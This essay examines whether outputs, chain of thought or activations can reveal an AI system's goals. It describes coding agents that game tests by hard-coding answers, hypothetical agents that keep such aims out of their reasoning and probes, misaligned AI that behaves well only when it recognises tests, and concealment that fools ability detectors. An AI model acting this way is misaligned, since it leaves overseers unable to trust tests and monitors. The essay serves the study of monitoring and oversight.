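# Can any single monitoring channel reveal an AI system's goals or risk level?

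## What an overseer can watch, and what it wants to know

Overseeing an AI system means detecting behaviour or properties that people do not want. An overseer cannot directly observe a system's aims or the harm it may do. The overseer can observe the system's words and actions, the reasoning text it writes along the way, and the numbers computed inside it while it runs. Each of these sources is a *channel*. Experts disagree about how far an overseer can rely on a single channel. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a post from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists among the open disputes whether watching actions, with safeguards that can block or undo them, is enough to prevent harm.

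The study behind that post, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues' *Loss of Oversight* (2026), names three occasions for oversight: audit before release, monitoring in use, and investigation after an incident. They differ in what an overseer can do with a channel. An auditor chooses the inputs and can run the model many times on variations of the same one. Someone monitoring a live system sees each run only once, on inputs chosen by users, and has to judge it in time to prevent harm. An investigator has only the data that was logged.

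### From prompt to finished code

Most of the systems in question are language models or agents that developers have built around them. A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are the model's *weights*. Training adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes, and this process, rather than a programmer, determines which features the network uses, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues explain in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). So even a developer who has all the weights does not have a readable list of what the model will do.

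When someone uses the trained model, software first converts the input text into tokens, which are integers that stand for words or pieces of words. The network transforms these layer by layer, and the numbers it computes along the way are its *activations*. Activations are computed anew for each input, while the weights stay fixed after training. The network then produces one more token, which is added to the text, and the computation repeats for the next token. Many current models use a good part of these tokens for intermediate reasoning, called the *chain of thought*, before they answer.

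An agent is a model plus *scaffolding*, the ordinary software that lets it use tools. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the two work together in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. For example, a developer has a program that fails several tests and asks the agent to make them pass. A test is a short script that runs the program on a chosen input and checks the result. The scaffolding combines the request with standing instructions and a list of tools into one prompt, and sends it to the model. The model produces some reasoning and then either a message to the user or a *tool call*, a request such as "run this command and report the output".

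Suppose the model outputs a command to display the first failing test. The scaffolding runs the command, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The model then outputs a call to edit a file, then another to rerun the tests, possibly continuing for hundreds of calls. The loop stops when the model outputs a message instead of a call, such as "All tests now pass." Bolin points out that the main output is often the code the agent has changed, rather than the message.

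### What "all tests pass" leaves open

The developer wanted working software and used the tests as a proxy for it. An agent trying to solve the task would find and fix the fault, but an agent trying only to pass the tests could write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. Both agents would end with the same message and the same passing test results.

Current agents produce this ambiguity. *SpecBench* (2026) is a benchmark of 30 programming tasks, ranging from small data-format readers to operating-system kernels. It scores each program on a visible set of tests, which the agent uses as feedback, and a held-back set, which combines features the way real users would. Every model could pass all the visible tests in every task. Pass rates on the held-back tests were lower, and the gap widened as the tasks grew more complex. *SpecBench* calls this the reward hacking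 gap, where reward hacking means earning a score without doing what the score stands for. The term may be a little too strong for any single case, since an agent that tried honestly but failed to foresee an unusual combination of features would also leave a gap.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes several ways an agent can pass tests without a real repair. It can alter the tests or the expected outputs, write code that branches on file names and sample inputs from the visible tests, or reason about hidden tests and the grader when deciding on its final change. The first two leave evidence in the files, but the third may leave evidence only in the agent's reasoning, or nowhere.

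*TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, bases its findings on the code. Its auditors look for hard-coded answers and for code that checks whether it is being tested, and they retry suspicious special cases with slightly different inputs. A remark in the transcript such as "let me just make the test pass" may support a finding but is never enough on its own. This rule seems sound for deciding whether the code is bad, but less clearly right for deciding what the agent intended. Even there, the remark is weak evidence, because an honest programmer halfway through a repair might type the same words.

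### Channels and the monitors that read them

An overseer of this agent can read three channels. *Outputs and actions* are the tool calls, changed files and closing message, which the overseer can read in the scaffolding that executes the model's requests. The *chain of thought* is part of the generated tokens and comes before a call or a message. *Activations* exist only while the network computes, so someone has to record them on the machines that run the model. UK AISI counts communication between agents as a further surface, but one agent's message to another is an output of the first and can go under outputs and actions. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) also describes monitoring at the hardware and at users' inputs, but this provides more information about the conditions of use than about the model's aims.

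A channel only supplies readings. A *monitor*, which can be a person, a program or another model, reads one or more channels and reaches a verdict. People do a shrinking share of this reading. Agents generate actions and outputs faster than their users can meaningfully review them, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), and Taylor notes in a summary of *Loss of Oversight* that AI systems increasingly monitor the chains of thought of other AI systems. A person could do little with activations unaided, because they are long lists of numbers. The simplest monitor for activations is a *probe*, a small classifier. Its makers collect activations from examples whose labels they know, such as true statements and lies, and fit a formula that weighs the numbers to tell the two apart. They then apply the formula to new activations.

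Poor monitoring results can be the fault of the monitor rather than the channel. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, had an open-weight model, DeepSeek-14B, analyse code for security holes, and had a jury of three OpenAI models grade each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury saw the code, the chain of thought, the final answer and even a reference answer. Its exact accuracy on 59 held-out cases was 0.42, lower than the 0.53 it would have scored by always answering "correct".

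In one case, DeepSeek-14B claimed that null characters embedded in a string would make a program write past the end of its memory buffer. The jury accepted this claim, but two human reviewers rejected it because the functions in question all stop at the same null character, so the copied text fits. Over the whole set, an expert given exactly the same inputs as the jury agreed moderately with the original human grader (a Cohen's kappa of 0.56, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is full agreement). The jury's kappa with either human was about 0.15. The inputs therefore contained at least some relevant information that the jury failed to extract. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger monitor might extract it.

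A monitor can also succeed without using the channel it is meant to test. In a second study by Li and colleagues, the prompt claimed that an expert endorsed a wrong answer, which often swayed the model. A monitor given the question, the chain of thought, the final answer and the correct answer correctly classified all 22 cases as swayed or unswayed. But a rule based only on the final answer did equally well, so the experiment gives no evidence that the chain of thought helped.

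### Four tiers of access to reasoning

How much of the reasoning a monitor gets depends largely on whose monitor it is. Li and colleagues distinguish four tiers, in order of distance from the computation:

- Tier I is the internal computation: activations, and the causal pathways through them.
- Tier II is the raw reasoning trace, the chain of thought exactly as the model generated it.
- Tier III is a processed trace, such as the summary that a provider releases in place of the raw text.
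- Tier IV is the user-facing explanation, the account that finally appears in an interface or a report.

Each step down can lose or distort information. Between Tiers I and II, the issue is *faithfulness*, or how far the chain of thought reflects the computation that produced the answer. A trace can read well and still omit what drove the result. A provider's summary of the raw trace may omit the hedging, backtracking and self-correction that a monitor would need to judge how sure the model was, and may make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. A user-facing explanation may go further and favour clarity, company policy or persuasion over accuracy.

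With the coding agent, the raw trace might run: not sure this is the real bug, the test only checks two dates, could handle just those two, no, that's cheating, but nothing else works, so special-case them. A fair one-line summary would be that the agent updated the date handling to resolve the failing tests. The summary is true, and it drops everything that bears on what the agent was trying to do. (The example is invented. The experiments of Li and colleagues cover Tiers I and II only, so the losses further down are a reasoned expectation and nobody should quote them as a measurement.)

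The tiers correspond to real differences in access. In Bolin's account of Codex, the software on the user's machine receives a summary of the reasoning and encrypted content that OpenAI's servers can decrypt. A customer who wants to monitor the agent's reasoning therefore works at Tier III, while OpenAI can work at Tier II and, because it runs the model, at Tier I. But the customer can read in full the tool calls that change their files, because those calls run on the customer's machine.

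### How to count a monitor's errors

Suppose a monitor gives each of nine runs of the coding agent a suspicion score from 0 to 100. Careful inspection later shows that the agent gamed the tests in four runs and worked honestly in five. The gamed runs scored 90, 80, 60 and 30, and the honest runs scored 70, 40, 20, 10 and 5.

If the overseer flags every score above 50, it misses one of the four gamed runs, a *miss rate* of 25 per cent. It also flags one of the five honest runs, a *false alarm rate* of 20 per cent. Lowering the threshold to 25 catches all the gamed runs but doubles the false alarm rate to 40 per cent. Because lowering one rate tends to raise the other, researchers often report the *AUROC* (AUC in some papers), which does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a random bad case scores higher than a random harmless one. Here the gamed run scores higher in 17 of the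 4 × 5 = 20 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.85. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect separation 1.

The probability that a flagged run is gamed depends on how common gamed runs are, though none of these figures do. If 20 runs in 10,000 are gamed and the threshold stays at 50 with the same error rates, the monitor catches 15 of the 20 but also flags 1,996 honest runs, so fewer than one flag in a hundred points to a gamed run. A monitor that never flagged anything would be right 99.8 per cent of the time. When gamed runs are this rare, accuracy is close to worthless unless it is reported with a baseline, like the always-"correct" rule that beat the jury.

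A high AUROC is also hard to interpret without a baseline. Li and colleagues trained probes on DeepSeek-14B's activations to detect whether its security reasoning contained a given step, such as identifying a vulnerability. The probes reached AUROCs between 0.84 and 0.98. But the activations came from the model rereading its own earlier text, and classifiers that saw only the text performed about as well, so the probes' scores are not evidence that the activations held information missing from the text.

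### Two questions about one agent

When all the tests pass, the developer still has to ask whether the agent is aiming to complete the task or only to pass the tests. The question also covers how the agent would act in situations nobody has tried yet, and there are competing accounts of what it takes for a system to have a goal in that sense.

The developer also has to ask how dangerous the agent is to deploy. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) follows an international safety guideline in defining risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. Both depend on the agent's surroundings as well as on the agent. An agent that games tests can do little damage if it is building a throwaway prototype and a person will read every line. An agent that sincerely tries to solve the task can do a great deal of damage if it has misunderstood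 the task and has write access to a hospital's live records.

Answering one question therefore doesn't answer the other, though the same reading may be evidence about both. A hard-coded constant in the changed files makes it more likely that the agent was aiming to pass the tests, and it is also a reason to worry about what the code will do in use. But to settle what the agent is aiming at, a channel would have to give different readings for any two agents with different aims. The message "all tests now pass" doesn't do this, because agents that aim only to pass the tests and agents that aim to write working code both send it.

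## What it would take for a channel to specify a property

A channel can be modeled as a function that takes a system and returns a reading, such as the closing message of a coding agent. Systems that return the same reading form a group. An overseer who has only that channel can tell which group a system belongs to, but can't distinguish between systems in the same group. The channel *specifies* a property if no group mixes systems that have the property with systems that lack it.

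By this definition, the message "all tests now pass" specifies whether the agent claimed success, but not what the agent was aiming for. We therefore have to assess a channel separately for each property.

Statisticians call a property of this kind *identifiable*. *Identification* (Dufour and Hsiao, 2008), an entry in the New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics, defines two versions of a model as observationally equivalent if they give the same probabilities to everything one could observe. A function of the model's parameters is identifiable if it has the same value in all observationally equivalent versions. *A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) extends the idea beyond models with parameters. It requires only a set of objects, a map from each object to what the observer sees, and a map from each object to what the observer wants to know.

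In one of their examples, an observer who sees only that a number's square is 4 can't tell whether the number is 2 or −2. If the universe contains no negative numbers, the same observation is enough to identify it. Similarly, whether a channel specifies an agent's goal depends on which agents the overseer is entitled to rule out beforehand. Lewbel (2018) makes the general point in *The Identification Zoo*, a survey of identification in economics, that identification always requires a model, even in a pure experiment.

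### Why more of the same data doesn't help

The economist Tjalling Koopmans coined the word "identifiability" in 1949 to distinguish errors caused by a finite sample from limits that remain "even from an infinite number of observations". Lewbel says researchers should consider these limits before estimating anything, by asking what unlimited data of the available type would settle.

Agents behave somewhat randomly, so each reading is a draw from a distribution of possible readings. Two agents belong to the same group when their distributions are identical. Jiao, Ho and colleagues (2026) prove in *Task-Aware Identifiability* that independent repetitions of the same channel cannot distinguish two such agents. If the agent being observed is equally likely to be either one, the best possible guess is wrong half the time, no matter how many readings the overseer takes.

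When the distributions differ, the lowest possible error rate is ½(1 − *d*), where *d* is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two agents give to any one set of readings. Suppose one agent passes the visible tests on every run and another passes on 90 per cent of runs. Then *d* is 0.1 for a single run, and the best guess is wrong 45 per cent of the time. After fifty independent runs, the error is ½ × 0.9⁵⁰, or about a quarter of one per cent. Repetition can therefore make a small difference easy to detect, but if both agents pass equally often, the error stays at 50 per cent however many runs there are.

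The result applies to repeated use of one fixed channel. A developer's held-back tests are a different channel, which may separate agents that the first one grouped together. An auditor, who chooses the inputs, is therefore better placed than someone who watches live traffic. However, *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that systems with different alignment can behave identically throughout an evaluation and differ outside it.

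### Four agents that pass the same tests

Four hypothetical coding agents, W, X, Y and Z, produce the same results in testing. W's goal is to write working code. The other three aim only to pass the tests, and would act differently from W on inputs that nobody has tried.

| Agent | Aim | Behaviour under test | Chain of thought | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | working code | passes everything | no mention of gaming | no flag |
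| X | passing the tests | passes everything | states the aim | no flag |
| Y | passing the tests | passes everything | no mention of gaming | flag |
| Z | passing the tests | passes everything | no mention of gaming | no flag |

(The probe misses X, perhaps because its makers trained it only on agents that keep such aims out of their reasoning.)

Behaviour under test doesn't distinguish between the four agents. The chain of thought distinguishes only X from the others, and the probe distinguishes only Y. Each channel by itself therefore fails to distinguish W, which has the intended goal, from at least two agents that don't have it, so none of the three specifies the goal. Someone who reads all three still can't tell W from Z.

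A single reading can identify a property even when the channel as a whole does not. Basse and Bojinov distinguish a property that is identifiable everywhere from one that is identifiable at a particular observation. If the four agents are the only candidates, a chain of thought that states the aim of passing the tests identifies the agent as X, because only X writes it. A chain of thought that doesn't mention gaming leaves three candidates. Economists use the term *set identification* when data narrow the possibilities without reducing them to one.

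As with squaring, what a channel specifies depends on the list of candidates. If a developer had good grounds to believe that every test-gaming agent writes down its aim, they could rule out Y and Z, and the chain of thought would then specify the goal. A developer who could rule out only Z would need both the chain of thought and the probe. Much of the disagreement about monitoring is over which agents a developer can justifiably rule out. The table can't settle this, because it shows only that such agents are possible. Whether anyone has built a Z, or will, is an empirical question, and searching for agents that one of these channels flags won't answer it.

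### Verdicts and what the monitor perceives

So far we have assumed that the overseer reads each channel perfectly. Real monitors miss some of the information a channel carries. For example, the jury of OpenAI models could not extract from its inputs what a human expert could. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026), a single-author preprint from October, builds a theory around this kind of loss.

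The theory's one axiom is that what an agent does depends on its input only through its *percept*, which is whatever the agent registers of the input. Inputs that produce the same percept form a cell, and the cells together make up the agent's *partition*. The basic lemma follows that if two inputs produce the same percept, anything the agent computes from it is the same for both. A monitor is an agent in this sense, and its verdict is computed from its percept, so it can't give different verdicts on two runs that it perceives as alike.

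Mahran sorts a monitor's inputs into cells, whereas the four-agent table sorts systems. The two fit together because those inputs are the channel's readings. A system produces a reading, the reading produces a percept in the monitor, and the percept produces a verdict. Each step can merge distinct cases, and later steps cannot separate them again. A better prompt or a more capable monitor can recover distinctions lost between reading and verdict, but neither can separate W from Z if their readings are the same.

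The theory's other main result is about what passing a test proves. Mahran illustrates it with a judge that marks worked solutions. Each solution has reasoning, which is either valid or flawed, and a final answer from 0 to 9, so there are twenty possible solutions. The judge checks only the final answer, so it can distinguish only ten cells of two solutions each. It sends a solution to an examinee and accepts any reply it can't distinguish from that solution, which here means any solution with the same final answer. Mahran calls this the *echo test*.

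An examinee that reads both the reasoning and the answer can pass on all twenty solutions by always replying with a valid solution that has the right final answer. An examinee that reads only the answer can pass with identical replies. But an examinee that misreads every 8 as a 3 has to give the same reply to a valid solution ending in 8 and a valid solution ending in 3, so it fails on at least one of them. A pass on all twenty shows that the examinee draws every distinction the judge draws, but not whether it draws others.

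An examinee that can distinguish all the inputs its evaluator can distinguish is able to pass any test the evaluator can grade, as long as every question has an acceptable answer. If an examinee treats two inputs as the same when no single answer is acceptable for both, it must fail on at least one of them once the evaluator has tested both. Passing therefore shows that the examinee can make at least the distinctions the test requires, but it never puts an upper limit on what the examinee can distinguish. Harder questions don't change this, though an evaluator that can make finer distinctions can raise the minimum.

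Suppose the examinee that reads the reasoning is hiding the fact that it does. A detector for hidden abilities that treats failure on the echo test as a sign of concealment will pass this examinee and flag the honest one that confuses 8 with 3.

A similar asymmetry holds for probes. If a probe gives different outputs for two inputs, the model's activations on those inputs must differ, but they may also differ when the outputs are the same, unless the probe preserves everything in the activations it reads. The absence of a flag on Z therefore doesn't prove that Z works internally like W. Mahran also derives results about added monitors, channels that the model controls, and exact imitation of a weaker model.

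How much weight can the theory bear? The lemma is secure, but mainly because it is close to a definition. Jiao and colleagues, who give essentially the criterion for specification used here, describe the underlying mathematical property as standard. The one-sided bound says more, and it needs stronger conditions:

- The evaluator has to try every input, or at least happen on a pair that the examinee merges. Mahran gives no estimate of how many attempts this takes.
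- The examinee can't carry memory from one question to the next, which excludes an agent that keeps notes.
- Perception has to be all-or-nothing. If the examinee replies at random, it can get lucky on a pair it merges, with a probability of at most a quarter, or 4⁻ᵐ if the evaluator tries each member of the pair *m* times.
- Copying counts as perceiving. A system that can repeat its prompt word for word draws every distinction in Mahran's sense, and passes the echo test without being competent at anything.

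The last condition makes the bound much weaker for language models, since they can easily copy a prompt. Mahran acknowledges this and treats their wrong answers as failures of competence rather than of discrimination. The bound also doesn't reveal goals, because an examinee can draw a distinction and be unable or unwilling to act on it. The theory shows that a more discriminating examinee could pose as a less discriminating one, but not that any system does. The lemma is the useful part for questions about an agent's goals.

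### Evidence that falls short of specifying

A reading that doesn't settle a property can still change how likely it is. Suppose 1 per cent of a coding agent's runs are gamed. A monitor catches 80 per cent of the gamed runs (a miss rate of 20 per cent) and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of the honest ones. In 10,000 runs there are then 100 gamed runs, of which the monitor flags 80, and 9,900 honest runs, of which it flags 495. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a flagged run is gamed is

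80 / (80 + 495) ≈ 14 per cent.

The monitor raises no alarm on 20 gamed runs and 9,405 honest ones, so a run without an alarm has a probability of 20 / 9,425, or about 0.2 per cent, of being gamed. An alarm raises the probability of gaming roughly fourteenfold, and silence cuts it to about a fifth of its initial value. Even so, six in seven alarms are false. Computer security researchers have known about this problem since Stefan Axelsson's 2000 paper on detecting intruders in networks, but *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) argues that the field still has no clear idea of how low a "low" false alarm rate must be.

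The strength of a reading as evidence is its *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the reading if the run is gamed divided by its probability if the run is honest. For the alarm this is 0.80 / 0.05 = 16, and for silence it is 0.20 / 0.95, or about 0.21. Multiplying the prior odds of gaming (1 to 99) by the ratio gives the new odds, so a reading with a ratio of 1 is no evidence. Alarms and silence would both be conclusive only if the monitor caught every gamed run and never flagged an honest one.

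Likelihood ratios also show how repeated tests can create false confidence. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) criticises a naive argument for an AI's safety. The argument starts from even odds that the AI is misaligned and the assumption that a misaligned AI would have an independent 1 per cent chance of misbehaving on each test. Each clean test then multiplies the odds of misalignment by 0.99, so after about a thousand clean tests they are below 1 in 20,000.

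The arithmetic is right, but the argument assumes that a misaligned AI misbehaves at the same rate in every situation. If a misaligned AI can recognise the tests and behaves perfectly in all of them, it is as likely as an aligned one to produce each clean result. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the odds are still even after a thousand tests.

### Deciding without certainty

One might object that specification is too high a standard. Doctors, insurers and airport security act on probabilities, and an overseer can do the same. Suppose releasing gamed code costs twenty times as much as having a person review a run. Review is then worthwhile whenever the probability of gaming is above 5 per cent, assuming the reviewer always catches it. A flagged run, at 14 per cent, is worth reviewing, and an unflagged one, at 0.2 per cent, isn't. The monitor helps the overseer decide which runs to review,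 even though it doesn't establish whether any particular run was gamed.

This objection is right that, for many decisions, a channel only needs to be informative. But the calculation used an 80 per cent hit rate and a 5 per cent false alarm rate, and someone has to measure those rates on cases like the ones the monitor will be applied to.

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond AUROC* how far a measured false alarm rate can be from the rate in real use. They studied detectors that read a model's internals to spot jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training. They set each detector's threshold to give 5 per cent false alarms on a curated set of harmless prompts, then ran it on harmless prompts from real users. On Llama-2, the false alarm rate rose to 23.6 per cent for one detector and 19.8 per cent for a simple linear probe. If the false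 alarm rate in the coding example were 23.6 per cent and the hit rate stayed at 80 per cent, an alarm would mean a 3.3 per cent chance of gaming. That is below the 5 per cent at which a review becomes worthwhile, so the overseer should ignore the alarm. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) also lists changes in the kind of input as an unsolved difficulty for both probes and language-model classifiers.

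False alarms are easier to deal with than misses, because harmless traffic is plentiful and an overseer can use it to reset the threshold. Measuring the miss rate requires reliably labeled bad cases. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that researchers lack such cases for strategic deception, where a system tries to create a false belief in order to achieve something. In one test scenario, a model plays a secret service agent who must answer the President's questions about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach and described its own ramrod posture and unwavering gaze. The benchmark's rules would count this as dishonest, but Smith and colleagues think the model was more likely writing fiction. A detector's hit rate on such examples may reveal little about its hit rate on a model that is really trying to mislead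 someone.

Labelling cases by their chain of thought counts a deception that never appears in the text as honesty, though Smith and colleagues consider the method sound for current models. In the four-agent table, this method would label X as gaming and the other three as honest. The probe's correct flag on Y would count as a false alarm, and its miss on Z as a correct pass. An error rate measured this way can look excellent while leaving out the deceptive agents that the chain of thought fails to reveal.

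If nobody knows the hit rate, the overseer can only calculate a range for the probability of gaming. With the same 1 per cent prior and 5 per cent false alarm rate, and a hit rate anywhere from zero to 100 per cent, the probability of gaming when the monitor raises no alarm is between zero and 1.05 per cent. The top of that range is slightly above the prior, so in the worst case the lack of an alarm gives no reassurance.

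Professional reviewers have run into the same difficulty. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside review of Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacked the abilities needed to scheme against its developers. The reviewers recommend thinking in likelihood ratios, but their main text gives no numerical estimates and grades the strength of the evidence in words. They considered the required probabilities highly subjective, the pieces of evidence overlapped, and the main disputes were over whether the tests measured the right thing and whether the results would carry over to deployment.

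More data would help with some of this, but perhaps not with the labels. To label a run as strategic deception or gaming, a researcher has to judge what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve. Smith and colleagues think this is at least difficult for current language models, and that the facts may not determine an answer.

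## What counts as an AI system's goal

A channel can specify an agent's goal only if there is a fact about what the goal is. The four-agent table stipulated that W wants working code and that X, Y and Z want to pass the tests. For a real agent, we need an account of what would make such a statement true. On the *predictive account*, an agent's goal is whatever aim best predicts its behaviour. On the *representation account*, it is a state inside the agent that drives its actions. On the *training account*, it is whatever training rewarded.

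Researchers also use the term *goal-directedness* for the degree to which a system pursues any goal at all. A high score does not necessarily show which goal the system has.

### The aim that best predicts behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett presented the predictive account in *Intentional Systems* (1971) and developed it in *True Believers* (1981). He describes three ways to predict what a system will do. The physical stance uses the system's composition and the laws of physics. The design stance relies on the assumption that the system will work as designed, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. Someone who takes the *intentional stance* treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act to get what it wants.

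In *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988), Dennett argues that a system really does have beliefs and desires, "whatever its innards", if the intentional stance reliably predicts much of its behaviour. He regards belief as "a perfectly objective phenomenon" rather than a convenient fiction. But he holds that an observer can discern it only by using this strategy, and can confirm it only by checking whether the strategy works.

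The predictions have to cover more than the agent's record so far. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) compares Dennett's view with one that reduces desires to behavioural dispositions, and finds that both depend on how an agent is disposed to act. So on the predictive account, W and Z have different goals even though their test records match, because they would act differently outside the tests.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) quantified this idea in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. They represent a goal as a utility function, which gives each outcome a value. An agent is goal-directed towards that function to the extent that its decisions can be predicted by assuming it is optimising the function.

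In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a grid with cheese on its left or right, and it moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of success a cheese-seeking mouse could have. For each level, they take the most random behaviour that achieves it, so that the model assumes as little as possible beyond the goal and the mouse's competence. They then pick the level that best predicts the real mouse, and compare its predictions with those of a coin toss:

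(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that moves at random scores zero, and one that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two moves. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable. MacDermott and colleagues note that giving worse-than-random performance a negative score would fix this, but they leave out that change for simplicity.

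The observer also has to choose which outcomes the goal could be about. If these include the agent's own actions, any agent that always does the same thing in the same situation gets a perfect score for the goal of doing what it does. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring goals over other variables, such as the mouse's position. They also warn that a low score may only mean the observer didn't measure the outcome the agent is pursuing.

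### A state that drives action

On the representation account, a system has a goal only if something inside it represents that goal and causes the behaviour, so successful prediction isn't enough. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) drew three requirements from sources including the philosopher Michael Bratman's work on planning. The internal state must be in place before the action starts, allow different means to the same end, and last until the action is finished.

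Researchers tested an open-weight coding model, Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, on programs with several listed sub-tasks, such as checking a list for palindromes. They found 122 attention heads (components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one) whose output encodes the next sub-task. A readout from these heads described the sub-task correctly more than 90 per cent of the time at the indentation of a new line, three tokens before its code began. When they transplanted the encoding from that position into an unfinished program in another language, the model wrote the same operation there in about 87 per cent of cases.

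This is evidence that an internal state causes the action, as the representation account requires. But the prompt had already spelled out the sub-tasks, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone could read out a goal the model hadn't been given.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, also looked inside models, in their case for signs of goal-directedness. They reasoned that an agent has to plan further ahead if only a few outcomes earn reward. In their language-model experiment, they fine-tuned copies of Llama-2-7B on maths problems. Some copies received a training signal from every token, others from only one random token per sequence. A classifier learned to tell the two groups apart by their activations, and it also separated copies fine-tuned on another maths dataset.

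This classifier detects how sparse the training signal was. Applied to the coding agents, it wouldn't reveal whether an agent wanted working code or passing tests. Xu and Rivera also say their definition of a goal relies on the intentional stance and is agnostic about internal structure. The activations are therefore evidence for a property defined by behaviour, not by internal state.

### The outcome that training rewarded

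People often say that a chess program's goal is to win because its training rewarded winning. If a system's goal is whatever its training rewarded, we would find that goal in the training records, which are not one of the three channels.

Training usually rewards several things at once, which is a problem for the training account. Suppose a mouse learns in mazes where the cheese is always in the top right corner. Training has rewarded it equally for reaching the cheese and for reaching the corner, so the training records don't show whether it will head for the cheese or the corner when someone moves the cheese. Similarly, training that rewarded passing tests could have produced all four coding agents. The training account would then give them the same goal and leave out the difference the developer cares about. Training records are therefore a poor way to define an agent's goal, though they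 may be good evidence about it.

### An argument that goals are in the eye of the beholder

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Behavioural measures depend on how the observer formalises agents, goals and environments.
2. Probes depend on what the observer takes internal states to mean.
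3. Both kinds of measure assume that goals can be listed and specified precisely enough to test for.
4. A measurement therefore shows how well a formal model fits a system, and doesn't reveal a property that the system has independently of the model.

To support the claim about behavioural measures, Rajcic and Søgaard put the mouse in a grid without any cheese. Every strategy is then equally good, so wandering is indistinguishable from pursuing cheese. This is less damaging than it looks because the measure of MacDermott and colleagues gives every mouse in this grid a score of zero, as Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge in a footnote. Zero is the right score if the measure is of evidence for a goal.

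Rajcic and Søgaard's example with two mice is harder to deal with. The mice compete for the same cheese and watch each other's moves. If one moves away, the other has to judge whether the first is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell, so a full model of one mouse must include its model of the other. They call such difficulties *measurement problems*, meaning that the quantity may have a definition but nobody can compute it in realistic settings. An observer could treat the second mouse's behaviour as a fixed part of the environment, but the score would then hold only for that behaviour.

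An observer also has to make assumptions about what the agent believes. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids to a goal square. They used probes to decode a rough map of the grid from the model's activations. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. An observer who saw only the moves might have concluded that the agent wasn't trying to reach the goal, when it may have been trying with a poor map. The figure needs some discounting because, with only four possible moves, a badly decoded map would make some mistakes look right by chance.

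Two observations support the claim about probes. First, different systems, or even different parts of one system, can implement the same goal in different ways, so a probe that works on one may fail on another. Second, a goal may depend partly on things outside the system. For example, a mouse may be searching for cheese while registering only that it is looking for something yellow.

Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two artificial classification tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is weak evidence against the probes overseers use, because those typically use activations rather than raw weights. Results from Sen Sharma and colleagues suggest that activations can reveal at least some sub-goals.

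The assumption that goals can be listed runs into what Rajcic and Søgaard call the *demarcation problem*, the problem of telling a system directed at one goal from a system directed at a more detailed version of it. For example, a tennis player may want to win a match, to win it by a certain margin, or to win it within a certain number of minutes. One can always add another condition, so no list of candidate goals to test can be complete.

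### How precise does a goal have to be?

Observers can distinguish some of these goals if they choose the right situation. For example, a tennis player who only wants to win can ease off when far ahead, while one who wants to win by a wide margin can't. However, there will always be finer distinctions that nobody has tested, and at some point there may be no fact about which goal the agent has. Dennett imagines a customer who asks for baked beans and has no number in mind when asked how many. Dennett thinks language often pushes people into stating desires more precisely than they hold them.

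The customer still wanted beans, even if there was no fact about exactly how many. A coarse description like this is often enough to predict or control what someone does. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly argues that an organisation such as a university department can reliably pursue new scientific insights without defining beforehand what would count as one.

For oversight, this means sorting goals into classes that call for different decisions. A developer doesn't need to know whether an agent wants to pass the tests or to pass them in under an hour if both goals would lead it to hard-code the answers, but does need to distinguish both from wanting working code. A channel could identify the class of an agent's goal without specifying the goal fully, provided the overseer draws the classes in the right places. "Wants the tests to pass" is too coarse to be useful to the developer,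 even though it predicts everything W and Z do under test.

Once an observer has fixed the candidate goals, the outcomes and the situations, they can calculate the score of MacDermott and colleagues. Anyone else who makes the same choices will get the same number, whatever answer they would like. Rajcic and Søgaard would probably accept much of this, since they are open to using such measures as practical tools as long as researchers state the assumptions. Their argument that measurement isn't objective shows that no measurement can identify *the* goal without such choices, but not that overseers can't get objective answers to narrower questions.

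### Three hard cases

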